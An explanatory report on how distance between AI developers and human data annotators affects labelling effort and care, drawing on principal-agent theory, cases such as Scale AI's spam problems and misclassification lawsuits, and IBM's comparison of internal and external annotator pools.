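# Internal and external annotators: how distance from the requester affects effort and care in labelling AI training data

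## Who labels AI training data, and why their effort is hard to see

Data annotation is the work of producing the labels, comparisons, model answers and scoring criteria that developers use to train and test AI systems. AI models now do some of this work, but people still do much of it. Some annotators belong to an internal pool, which means they are employees of the organisation that wants the data and talk directly to the researchers who defined the task. Others belong to an external pool and work through an online platform or a vendor (a company that recruits and manages annotators and sells their output). They may never learn whose model they are training. External annotation is a large industry. Mercor, a vendor founded in 2023, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In January, Fortune (2026) had reported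 a daily total of about $2 million, with advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts.

Requesters receive labels with very little evidence of how annotators chose them. An annotator who glances at two answers can submit the same label as one who reads them closely. Economists analyse this problem with principal-agent theory, which concerns work that one party delegates to another and cannot fully observe. The theory gives a reason to expect less effort from people whom the requester cannot watch. "Effort" here means whatever the annotator puts into the work, including time and attention. "Care" is the part of effort that improves a label but does not show in what the requester measures.

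### What annotators produce

The simplest request is to choose between two answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two replies to a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress first, then suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across. The annotator marks which reply is better, often on a scale that also records by how much. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then adjust the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly. The method relies on it being easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

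People still compare AI replies on a large scale. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several candidate replies. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs at least a dollar in 2026, and sometimes more than ten, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. Leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

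Annotators also write example answers, which the system learns to imitate. An annotator who is asked how to sleep better might write a short paragraph recommending a fixed bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a dark room. AI models have taken over most of this writing, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

Demand has moved towards rubrics, which are lists of scoring criteria. Lambert reproduces one for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some of its ten items are hard rules requiring exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Others are looser principles, such as avoiding needless detail. A language model can then score any number of answers against the list. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens writing rubrics to designing the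 bar exam for lawyers.

The shift happened because computers can check some kinds of work but not others. A program either compiles or it does not, so models can learn to code by trial and error. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, and AI companies have collectively paid professionals billions of dollars to write one, as Josh Dzieza reported in *You Could Be Next* (2026), an article for The Verge and New York Magazine. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends basing criteria on expert guidance and weighting them so that factual correctness counts for more than style. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a procedure that collects a fixed amount of expert grading once and turns it into weighted criteria, which a language model applies from then on. This saves expert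 time, but if nobody catches a careless mistake in the original grading, it affects every answer the model scores afterwards.

### From developer to annotator

In Lambert's account, a developer buying comparison data typically signs a contract with a vendor, and the two then agree on instructions, which are long documents full of corner cases and priorities. The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a contract of around $500,000. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, because the first weeks are partly spent working out what the task should be.

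The vendor's side also has several layers. Dzieza follows a worker he calls Katya, who answered a job advertisement from a company called Crossing Hurdles and found that she was applying to Mercor. She joined several hundred people who were writing sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client".

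Vendors sometimes buy labour from one another as well. *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge, reports that the labelling company Scale AI asked Mercor for a thousand programmers, which put two companies between the AI developer and the person writing the code. Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody later decided to bypass Scale, after the engineers he had recruited complained of missed pay.

### The principal-agent model

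In principal-agent theory, the principal wants work done, and the agent does it and knows more about how it was done. A labelling chain contains several such pairs. The developer is principal to the vendor, and the vendor is principal to its annotators and to its reviewers, whose diligence is no easier to see. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the chain to one company and one annotator who compares answers, which is enough to show the difficulty of observing effort.

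The company first offers a contract. The annotator accepts or declines it and, after accepting, chooses how much effort to make. The company cannot see that effort directly, so it pays according to a noisy signal of it, such as the result of an audit.

Liu and colleagues write the annotator's benefit as *G*(*w*) − *E*(*q*), where *w* is the payment, *G* is what the money is worth to the annotator, *q* is the quality of the work (roughly, the share of items that get full attention) and *E* is the effort that this quality requires. *E* rises with quality, and each further improvement takes at least as much effort as the one before. The company's benefit is the value of the labels minus the payment. There is little doubt that annotation is a burden. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: When the Math Ain't Enough*, the transcript of a tutorial at a 2023 machine-learning conference, records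 that everyone in the room wanted to do reinforcement learning from human feedback, but only five or perhaps ten people wanted to annotate the data.

The contract has to meet two conditions. Under the participation constraint, the annotator must expect to be at least as well off accepting the work as turning it down. Under the incentive constraint, the effort the company wants must also be the effort that leaves the annotator best off, given the contract's pay terms.

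Some invented figures illustrate what the second condition adds. Suppose a carefully labelled batch is worth $200 to the company and a skimmed batch $100. The annotator values the effort of careful reading at $60, the effort of skimming at $20, and the other uses of her time at $40. If the company could see effort, it would offer $100 for careful work and nothing for skimming. She would accept, since $100 covers both her effort and the time she gives up, and the company would gain $100. Economists call this ideal case the first-best.

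If the company cannot see the annotator's effort and still pays a flat $100, she does better by skimming. Skimming leaves her with $80 after accounting for her effort, instead of $40, while the company pays $100 for a batch worth $100. This problem is called moral hazard, where a worker whose effort nobody can see may supply less of it than the principal paid for.

A quality check helps. If careful batches pass 90% of the time and skimmed batches 50%, careful work raises the chance of passing by 40 percentage points, so a $100 bonus for passing is just enough to offset the extra $40 of effort. With base pay of $10, the careful annotator earns $100 on average, exactly as in the ideal case. But one time in ten, her careful work fails the check and she earns only $10. Most people dislike that risk and would want higher average pay to accept it. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, this risk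 aversion separates the real case, which economists call the second-best, from the ideal one. The quality of the check also matters a great deal, because if skimmed batches passed 80% of the time, the bonus would have to be $400.

### Four parts of distance

The distance between a requester and an annotator has four parts: employment (who hires the annotator, and on what terms), communication (whether the annotator can talk to the people who defined the task), intermediaries (the companies between the two), and observability (how much of the work the requester can watch or check).

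How closely annotators are observed and how much they communicate with the developer can vary separately, so annotators don't all fit on a single scale from in-house employee to anonymous gig worker. Katya's vendor, Mercor, required her to install monitoring software, which let it observe her working far more closely than most office managers observe their staff. Yet she had no communication with the developer, and did not know which company's AI she was training or what the project was for. Software of this sort can also record only activity on a computer, not whether the person thought about the answer.

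*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI to work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors were external workers, but they could ask the project team questions in a shared chat room.

The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes other combinations among the four freelance journalists interviewed. Bisma Farooq labelled data for the vendor Invisible Technologies and earned more when she completed more tasks. Bettina Blass instead worked directly with a small German start-up for a year and a half, at an hourly rate, writing the rules its tool uses to turn press releases into news articles.

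The simple model directly covers only observability. Employment matters indirectly, because a worker with a steady job has more to lose by being caught skimming. Each intermediary adds another contract with its own hidden effort. The model mostly leaves out communication, since it assumes that the annotator already knows what good work looks like.

### Three causes of a bad label

Bad labels often have causes other than low effort. The annotator may not have known what the requester wanted, or may not have been able to do the task. Principal-agent theory of hidden effort mainly addresses lack of effort. A bonus does not help an annotator who has misread the instructions, and it cannot quickly give a generalist a cardiologist's expertise.

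Misunderstanding is probably common. The speaker at the 2023 tutorial, who had studied crowdsourcing since 2012 and spent four years at a large labelling platform, said the core challenge in data labelling is getting annotators to understand the task as the requester does. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, US data workers complain of unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training, as well as time pressure. Several of the InstructGPT team's precautions seem meant to address these problems. The team used a screening test to assess candidates' ability, and provided detailed instructions, onboarding and the chat room to help annotators understand the task.

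These categories overlap. Liu and colleagues name exhaustion and lack of expertise as common sources of poor annotation. They do not assume that annotators mean harm, but they expect them to drift into random labels to save effort when nobody assesses the work. Exhaustion is hard to classify because a tired annotator may be unwilling to concentrate or no longer able to. Effort also affects understanding, because annotators have to read the long instruction document. The distinction still matters when distance appears to lower quality. If external annotators do worse because they cannot ask questions, a requester who responds with stricter audits has misdiagnosed the problem.

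### Why the labels themselves reveal so little

Many labels have no objective standard to check them against. Reasonable people will disagree about whether a panicking user needed a blunt reply or a sympathetic one, and an annotator who picks the less popular reply may have thought hard about it. Liu and colleagues list this as the first of two obstacles to judging annotators, because a surprising label is not proof of a mistake when people legitimately hold different preferences. They cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but these rates don't measure how much of the noise comes from carelessness.

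The second obstacle is that nobody can judge an annotator's effort from the finished model. Before training, developers pool each annotator's labels with those of many others, and often with AI-generated data. They then evaluate the model on dozens of measures. If it turns out worse than they hoped, its scores do not show whose labels were at fault. The evidence also comes late. In the six-week contract Lambert describes, the developer hopes to see the data improving the model by week four or five, after the annotators have delivered most of the batches.

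AI assistance can also make annotators' effort harder to see. In many projects, a model now proposes a label and the annotator confirms or corrects it. If the model is right 99 times in 100, an annotator who accepts every suggestion unread will be 99% accurate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) discusses Bastani and Cachon's result that, under contracts that pay for accuracy, the payment needed to keep people checking grows in inverse proportion to the model's error rate. If the error rate halves, the required payment roughly doubles, because the annotator's attention makes a difference half as often.

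Errors are easier to trace in rubrics than in comparisons. A rubric's score is a weighted sum of named criteria, so a developer who sees an odd result can find the criterion responsible and correct it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* stresses this advantage. Its procedure also tests each rubric against the experts' own ranking of answers before using it for training, but that test still depends on how carefully the experts ranked the answers.

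## Choosing between employees, contractors, vendors and crowds

A developer that needs labels can employ annotators, hire freelancers directly, buy the data from a vendor, or post items on a crowd platform, where anyone who qualifies can label them for a small payment each. Price, speed and the range of skills available all affect the choice. Economists also consider how much of a good annotator's work the developer can measure.

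### Counting labels and reading answers

The simple principal-agent model treats effort as a single quantity. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, or one task with several aspects, and worked out the best contract when the principal can measure only some of them. One of their examples was a dispute over paying schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills the tests covered and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

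An annotator faces a similar choice when she divides an hour between recording labels and reading the answers carefully. The software counts her labels, but nobody measures how carefully she reads. Suppose, with invented figures, that recording a label takes one minute and reading the two answers carefully takes three more. In an hour she can finish 15 careful labels, each worth $4 to the company, or 60 unread ones, which are worth nothing. If she earns a flat $30 an hour and finds reading no more tiring than clicking, she has no reason to ignore a request to read carefully, and the company gets $60 worth of labels for $30. If the company adds 50 cents per label, she earns $37.50 an hour for careful work and $60 for skimming, so she skims, and the company pays $60 for worthless labels. Even a bonus of one cent per label would favour skimming, because it would add 60 cents an hour to her pay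 if she skims and 15 cents if she reads carefully.

In the formal version, the annotator spends *t*₁ on reading and *t*₂ on recording, at a personal cost *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) that depends only on the total. Her pay is *αx* + *β*, where *x* is a noisy count of labels, *β* is a fixed sum and *α*, the incentive strength, is the amount each additional counted label adds to her pay. The work is worth *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) to the company, which is zero if *t*₁ is zero, however many labels she records. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will willingly do some work without a bonus.

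When *α* is zero, the annotator puts in as much effort as she is willing to give without incentive pay and does not mind how she divides it, so she follows the company's instructions. With any positive *α*, she earns more for each minute she moves from reading to recording, so she stops reading and the work loses its value. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even for an annotator who does not mind risk. This is known as the multitask problem, in which rewarding the measured part of a job draws effort away from the unmeasured part.

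The result depends heavily on the assumption that reading is no more unpleasant per minute than clicking. An annotator who finds reading more unpleasant will skim even on a flat wage, as in the simple model, because fixed pay removes a reason to neglect reading without giving a reason to do it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that, in less extreme cases, the harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the reward should be for any other activity that competes with it for the worker's time. The conclusion can reverse if the two activities help each other. For example, studying the instructions closely may help an annotator label later items faster, in which case a reward for speed would also encourage some studying. Piece rates are also safer when quality is measured well. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers rarely use piece rates, and that those who do often monitor quality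 carefully.

In their analysis, an employer can encourage a task through pay, but also by restricting whatever competes with it, such as personal business during working hours. Such restrictions are most useful when the work is hard to measure. Employers have little power to restrict what people do at home, so the theory predicts more performance pay for home workers. This is a problem for anyone supervising remote annotators, because performance pay discourages careful reading.

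Job design can avoid part of the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, even if the two workers are equally able. A developer could send items with checkable answers to a crowd paid per item, and give long, debatable comparisons to people on a fixed wage. Giving everyone a mixture would be worse, because annotators would put their effort into the items that are easy to count and neglect the comparisons.

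### Why fixed pay and close control usually come with employment

Holmstrom and Milgrom distinguish employees from contractors by who owns the assets they work with, meaning anything whose value depends on how well the worker looks after it, such as a machine or customer goodwill. A contractor who owns her equipment has a reason to maintain it, so a client can tie her pay closely to output with little fear that she will neglect it. An employee whose pay rose steeply with output would wear out her employer's equipment, so employers do better to pay a fixed wage. In the model, employment becomes more attractive as measurement gets noisier and as workers become more averse to risk.

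Their everyday examples fit this pattern. A magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed salary. Fast-food chains run some restaurants themselves and franchise others that are otherwise much alike. A franchisee pays the chain at most 10% of sales and keeps the rest, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit bonus based on sales or profit.

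Holmstrom and Milgrom (1994) added freedom from direct control to the argument. In *The Firm as an Incentive System*, they proposed that it complements strong performance pay and workers' ownership of assets, so using any one of the three makes the others more worthwhile. A worker who owns her tools and keeps most of what she earns needs little supervision, because she bears the cost of her own mistakes. A worker on a fixed wage has less reason to stay on task, so her employer gains more from setting her hours and telling her how to work. They therefore expected the three to rise and fall together across firms, with weak incentives and close control in employment, and strong incentives and freedom in independent contracting.

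An external annotator who earns a fixed amount per label fits neither combination. She is a contractor and is paid like one, but her careful reading improves a model that the developer owns. The closest thing she has to an asset of her own is her record with the platform or vendor, and careful reading improves that record only if somebody notices it. The theory therefore gives strong reason to expect her to neglect careful reading.

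In a later model, Raith, of the University of Rochester, also examines why firms hire employees instead of buying labour from contractors. He concludes that multitasking and ownership of important assets matter much less to that choice than earlier work suggested. His conclusion is about whom firms hire, so a developer could accept it and still worry that rewarding speed will spoil the labels.

### Evidence from sales staff and truck drivers

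Some of the best-known evidence comes from American electronics manufacturers in the 1980s, many of which sold components through their own sales staff in some districts and independent representatives in others. Erin Anderson compared the two arrangements in *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee* (1985). Holmstrom and Milgrom report that the best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure an individual's sales, for example because several people had worked on the same deal. Firms also employed salespeople more often where tasks other than selling mattered, such as promoting new products. The amount of firm-specific training a salesperson needed, which a rival theory emphasised, made no significant difference.

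These findings match the multitask model closely, but they are correlations and rely on managers' impressions of what was hard to measure. They also concern whom firms hired, so Anderson's comparison does not establish that employees served customers better than representatives would have in the same districts.

Measurement changed in American trucking in the late 1980s, when haulage companies began to install on-board computers that recorded how drivers used their trucks, including their speed. Before that, a company could see when a load arrived but not how the driver had treated the engine on the way. Drivers who owned their trucks paid for the fuel and the wear, so they had a reason to drive gently. An employee could drive fast and then take a longer break.

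*Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) used US government truck surveys from 1987 and 1992 to compare parts of the industry where on-board computers spread quickly with parts where they spread slowly. Driver ownership fell more where more trucks had computers, and the link was stronger for long hauls. Once companies could see how people drove, they had less need to make drivers bear the costs by owning their trucks, so they could own the trucks themselves and employ the drivers. Companies may have bought computers partly because they already planned to employ more drivers, but comparing changes over time is still more persuasive than looking at a single year.

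Poor measurement went with employment in sales, while better measurement led to employment in trucking, because different things were hard to observe in the two industries. Sales managers paid salaries because they could not measure output well enough to base pay on it. Haulage companies could measure deliveries but not the care drivers took, so they had relied on drivers owning their trucks. Labelling resembles trucking in that output is easy to count and care is hard to observe, but annotators have never owned anything comparable to the truck.

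A related study by Baker and Hubbard, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), found that devices which mainly recorded drivers' behaviour led shippers to use their own fleets more. More advanced devices, which also showed dispatchers where each truck was, favoured independent haulage firms, because those firms could use the information to find loads for the return trip. Information that helps to coordinate work can therefore lead firms to outsource it, even though it also makes workers easier to watch.

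### Predictions for labelling

Applied to labelling, the theory implies that developers should use employees, or at least people on hourly pay, for work whose quality is hard to check, and piece-paid crowds where they can test the answers cheaply. It also predicts that if two pools understand a task equally well and have the same ability, the pool that earns more for going faster will finish more labels per hour and take less care over whatever nobody checks. This gap should narrow if the requester pays both pools in the same way or starts measuring care.

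Several findings would count against the second prediction. One would be that piece-paid strangers take as much care as employees over details they know nobody will check. Another would be that the gap in quality closes as soon as external annotators can ask the researchers questions, with no change in pay or checks, which would mean that misunderstanding had caused the gap. If a gap remained after a requester had equalised pay, checks and communication, it would point towards differences in ability or in loyalty to the organisation.

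The hiring prediction looks doubtful in its simplest form. Rubrics for law, medicine and finance are among the hardest products to check, yet developers buy many of them from contractors whom outside vendors recruit. However, vendors often pay these experts by the hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are advertising $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys. Some vendors also monitor contractors' computers. These arrangements combine the weak incentives and close control that Holmstrom and Milgrom associate with employment, although the workers are not legally employees.

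Fluctuating demand is a plausible reason for developers to use contractors rather than permanent staff. Dzieza reports that Katya's first project for Mercor paused two days after she started, and that a supervisor soon announced it was cancelled. The company's next offer asked her to sign a contract and join an induction call 45 minutes later, on a Sunday evening. A developer with permanent staff would have had to find other work for several hundred people when the first project stopped, and to hire faster than most personnel departments can when the next offer went out. A developer may also need a tax lawyer for ten hours and then not again for months. The multitask model leaves out these considerations, which may well outweigh the loss of care.

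### What a vendor adds

A developer that uses a vendor also pays it to check the annotators' work. Checking takes time and specialist skill, so having one vendor do it for many clients can save money. Roland Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, identified another advantage. A developer may promise to audit an annotator's work, but an audit costs money, and once the labels arrive, a developer that believes the threat has worked may as well skip it. The annotator can foresee this and put in less effort. A separate supervisor whose pay depends on carrying out checks has less reason to skip them, which makes the threat believable.

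This advantage depends on what the developer pays the vendor for. Suppose a vendor receives $10 for each accepted item and pays an annotator $4 to produce it. Its reviewer finds a bad item, which would cost another $4 to replace. If the developer catches one bad item in ten and claims back the $10, passing the item on costs the vendor $1 on average, so the vendor does better to pass it on. Replacing it would be cheaper only if the developer imposed a penalty of more than $40 for each bad item it caught, or checked a much larger share of the work. A vendor that hopes for further contracts has more to lose, but only if the developer can eventually trace poor results to the vendor's data.

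Jean Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, modelled a supervisor and a worker who collude against the principal. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the worker, and can hide it but not invent it. The worker would pay the supervisor to hide damaging evidence, up to the amount she would lose if it were reported. To prevent this, the principal must either reward the supervisor at least that much for reporting the evidence or reduce the worker's loss. Stronger penalties for annotators therefore give them more reason to collude with reviewers. They can do this without a payment, as when two contractors who review each other's work both gain by being lenient.

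Each added layer can also weaken supervision. If every level of a chain passes on 90% of the care intended by the level above, three levels pass on about 73%. *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) showed that such losses limit how large a firm can usefully grow when workers know in advance when they will be checked, because they can slacken the rest of the time. If checks are random and unannounced, a hierarchy can add layers without running into that limit. For a labelling chain, this favours hidden checks at every level, including checks on the vendor's reviewers.

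### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024 illustrates several of these problems. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore's article for the news site Futurism, summarises an investigation by the magazine Inc., which obtained internal documents and spoke to former contractors. Scale ran a programme called Bulba Experts to train Google's AI systems, and was supposed to staff it with experts in the relevant fields. The contributors were independent contractors who worked through two Scale platforms, Remotasks and Outlier.

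Many of the contributors were not experts. A former contributor told Inc. that the work often required advanced degrees that people did not have. A former queue manager at Remotasks, whose job was to review and approve contributors' work, said clients asked for particular degrees but nobody verified them. The internal documents describe a large volume of what Scale called spam, which included gibberish, false information and explanations generated with ChatGPT. Former contractors said many spammers still got paid.

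The first check to fail was the screening of annotators before they were hired. Economists call this adverse selection, where an offer attracts people whose unsuitability the requester cannot see. A project that pays expert rates without verifying expertise will attract people who have none, and a bonus for careful work would not have solved that problem.

Review, the second safeguard, also failed, largely because there were too few reviewers. The queue manager said that there were not enough people to track spammers down, and that the team responsible for assigning contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group. The threat of dismissal was weak too, because some of the spammers Scale caught returned using a VPN, which disguises a computer's location. In principal-agent terms, a worker who can come back under a new name loses little by being caught. The reviewers seem to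 have had too much to read, and nothing in Landymore's account suggests that they took bribes or traded favours.

Scale's countermeasures were crude. It advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect AI-written text, and some memos called for excluding contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Egypt, which penalises honest workers along with spammers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets, open to anyone with the link, that labelled named contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Other documents listed people Scale had banned by mistake.

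A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that its story contained many inaccuracies, and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before any data went to customers. Both accounts could be partly true, since a vendor can receive a great deal of spam and remove most of it. Landymore wonders how much spam reached Google's models but gives no figure. The case is good evidence that a large vendor's entry checks can fail on an important contract, but weaker evidence that the client received bad data. It also doesn't show whether Google's own employees would have produced better work.

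Google and Scale later parted because Meta, a competitor of Google, bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion in 2025. A vendor that serves several developers learns something about what each is building, so a client has reason to care who owns the vendor.

### Who hires annotators in 2026

Most large developers still rely heavily on contractors from other companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Mercor supplies workers who train models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Thousands of such contractors train Google's AI, according to a Guardian investigation that the sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduced on his blog in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One of them, a technical writer from Texas, first heard of the work when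 a recruiter messaged her about a vaguely titled writing job.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is the main exception. It employs many of its annotators, whom it calls AI tutors, but has repeatedly changed the team. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reports that the company added about 700 people to its annotation team from February 2025, then dismissed about 500 in September. At the same time, it announced plans to increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold. Bhowmik's *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (2026) reports that many of those dismissed that autumn were generalists.

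In early 2026, xAI recruited accountants, scientists, bankers and comedians. It made further layoffs in March, and by June it had paused the hiring of specialists. People familiar with the matter said the personnel department could not keep up with the number of applicants, and they did not expect the pause to be permanent. Because xAI employed its specialists directly, it had to do the recruitment and screening that its competitors pay vendors to do. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that a few days after the pause, the company put an engineer from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet service, in charge of the Grok training team, which still included hundreds of experts.

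xAI merged with SpaceX in 2026, and its job advertisements now appear under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *AI Tutor* (2026), an advertisement for humanities specialists from September, offers US candidates $35 to $75 an hour and says that tutors may be full-time employees, part-time employees or contractors. The contractors choose their own hours. All of them are to work with engineering teams on designing rubrics and evaluation tasks, so in this case even a contractor may have closer contact with the developer than most vendors' workers do.

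Employing annotators does not remove every layer between them and the engineers. In *Manager, Human Data Operations*, SpaceXSI advertises for a manager to oversee several team leads, who in turn oversee the tutors. The manager's duties include representing the tutors and connecting team leads with the engineers. The advertisement mentions three measures of performance: how often reviewers send work back, how much of their time tutors spend on tasks, and how long work takes to complete. If managers press tutors hard on the last two, employees will face a version of the multitask problem despite being paid hourly, because a person who fears dismissal responds to targets much as a person on piece rates does.

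### When close control makes a contractor an employee

Requesters who closely supervise contractors risk having them classified as employees, because many legal systems treat control as evidence of employment. Employees typically have rights that contractors lack, such as a minimum wage and overtime pay, so the classification can considerably change the cost of a labelling project.

California's rule is especially strict. Its "ABC test" presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves all three of these conditions: the worker is free from the company's control and direction, does work outside the company's usual business, and customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind as that work.

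Former contributors have used this test against Scale AI. Steve McKinney sued the company in December 2024, alleging that its software took periodic screenshots of contributors' computers, and that the company cut their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims but later agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle them, without admitting liability. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, reports that a San Francisco court has preliminarily approved the settlement. It covers people who worked as contributors while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026.

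The case settled without a court deciding whether annotators are employees. King & Siegel argue that vendors would struggle with the second part of the test as well as the first, because producing labelled data is a vendor's usual business. If they are right, a vendor in California could fail the test even if it stopped taking screenshots.

Other cases are unresolved. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* describes a similar suit that the firm filed in May 2025 against Surge AI, another large vendor, alleging that it failed to pay for overtime and training time. Kaufman Dolowich's *The Recorder, ‘Hidden Workforce’* (2026) shows that lawsuits over the classification of AI trainers were still pending in California in July, and quotes one of the firm's lawyers, who expects such suits to gain traction.

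In May 2026 a worker sued Mercor in a federal court in Texas, accusing it of misclassifying more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that in June Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration. Arbitration is private, and workers often have to bring their claims one at a time, which makes a broad ruling on annotators' status less likely. Federal regulators have been less active. The Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale in May 2025, according to the local news site Gazetteer SF.

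The European Union's Platform Work Directive of October 2024 also requires member states to presume an employment relationship where the facts indicate that a digital labour platform controls and directs a person's work. A platform that disagrees must prove otherwise. The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put the rules into national law, and it covers work done entirely online. Each country's own law helps to determine what counts as control, so the same annotation platform may be presumed an employer in one country but not in another. Platforms must also tell workers about automated monitoring, and a human must take any decision to suspend or close an account, which directly affects vendors that remove suspected spammers in bulk.

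Privacy law also restricts monitoring, whatever a worker's employment status. On 27 October 2026 the campaign group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about the tracking and biometric identity checks on Scale's Outlier platform. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), Scale replied that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, and regulators have not found any wrongdoing. Identity checks are an obvious way to stop banned spammers returning under new names, so a decision against Scale could make failures like those in its work for Google harder to prevent.

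A requester can reduce the legal risk by checking finished labels instead of watching people produce them. An audit leaves annotators free to decide when and how to work, while compulsory screen recording and fixed time limits look much more like an employer's control. Audits work well when someone can tell good labels from bad ones. If nobody can do that cheaply, the requester has more reason to supervise the work itself, and employing the annotators is the legally safer way to do so.

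## What happened when close and distant pools did the same task

For about a year from May 2024, IBM gave the same job to an internal and an external pool of annotators. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared the seven internal annotators, who dealt directly with the researchers, with the 40 external ones, who could reach the researchers only through an intermediary.

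### IBM's two pools

The annotators wrote conversations to test chatbots that look up documents before they answer. An annotator plays the user and asks a question. The software finds at least three passages and drafts an answer from them. She marks which passages are relevant, searches for better ones, and corrects the answer until the passages support everything in it. Then she asks the next question. A question that the chatbot answers perfectly is no use as a test, so she has to think of questions that make it fail and then correct the answers.

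IBM paid the internal annotators by the hour. They could message the researchers, get a personal reply and meet them on video calls. The external annotators worked through a professional annotation company, which paid them for each accepted conversation, and they might have to redo rejected ones for no extra pay. They sent questions to a company representative, who met the researchers once a week and decided how to pass on the answers.

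In a pilot, the two pools performed similarly. External conversations averaged 4.0 turns (a turn is a question and its answer), with 1.1 corrected answers and 4.5 different relevant passages. Internal ones averaged 3.7 turns, with 1.5 corrected answers and 4.0 passages. Both pools asked questions that were too easy, so the researchers revised the guidance, added worked examples and built reminders into the software. The internal annotators also had meetings and a further short trial with live feedback. The results were very different in the main phase.

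| Main phase averages | External, per conversation | Internal, per conversation | External, per turn | Internal, per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 4.2 | 7.6 | – | – |
| Corrected answers | 3.0 | 7.0 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Searches | 6.2 | 12.7 | 1.48 | 1.67 |
| Different relevant passages | 7.3 | 17.1 | 1.74 | 2.25 |

The internal conversations had more than twice as many corrections and passages, but they were also almost twice as long. If the external annotators had continued at their own rate for 7.6 turns, they would have corrected about 5.4 answers and found about 13.2 passages. By that estimate, length explains about 60% of the gap in both measures. Longer conversations are also useful in themselves, because later turns tend to be harder for chatbots. Internal annotators still corrected a noticeably larger share of answers, 92% compared with 71% for external annotators.

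Internal annotators also reported spending longer on each conversation, an average of 60 to 75 minutes compared with 30 to 45 for external annotators. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute this difference to the external annotators taking less care. But the two pools spent similar amounts of time per turn, roughly 8 to 10 minutes for internal annotators and 7 to 11 for external ones. All these times are rough because the annotators estimated them from memory.

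Internal annotators then reviewed conversations from both pools. They kept 110 of 127 internal conversations (87%) and 173 of 251 external ones (69%). They also kept 53 of 75 conversations written by a language model (71%), close to the external rate, although the model's conversations drew on a much narrower range of passages. The external company's own checkers had already rejected 309 of the first 800 conversations, so the averages in the table cover only the external work that passed that first check. If the 251 were typical of the conversations that passed it, about 42% of the external pool's original work passed both checks.

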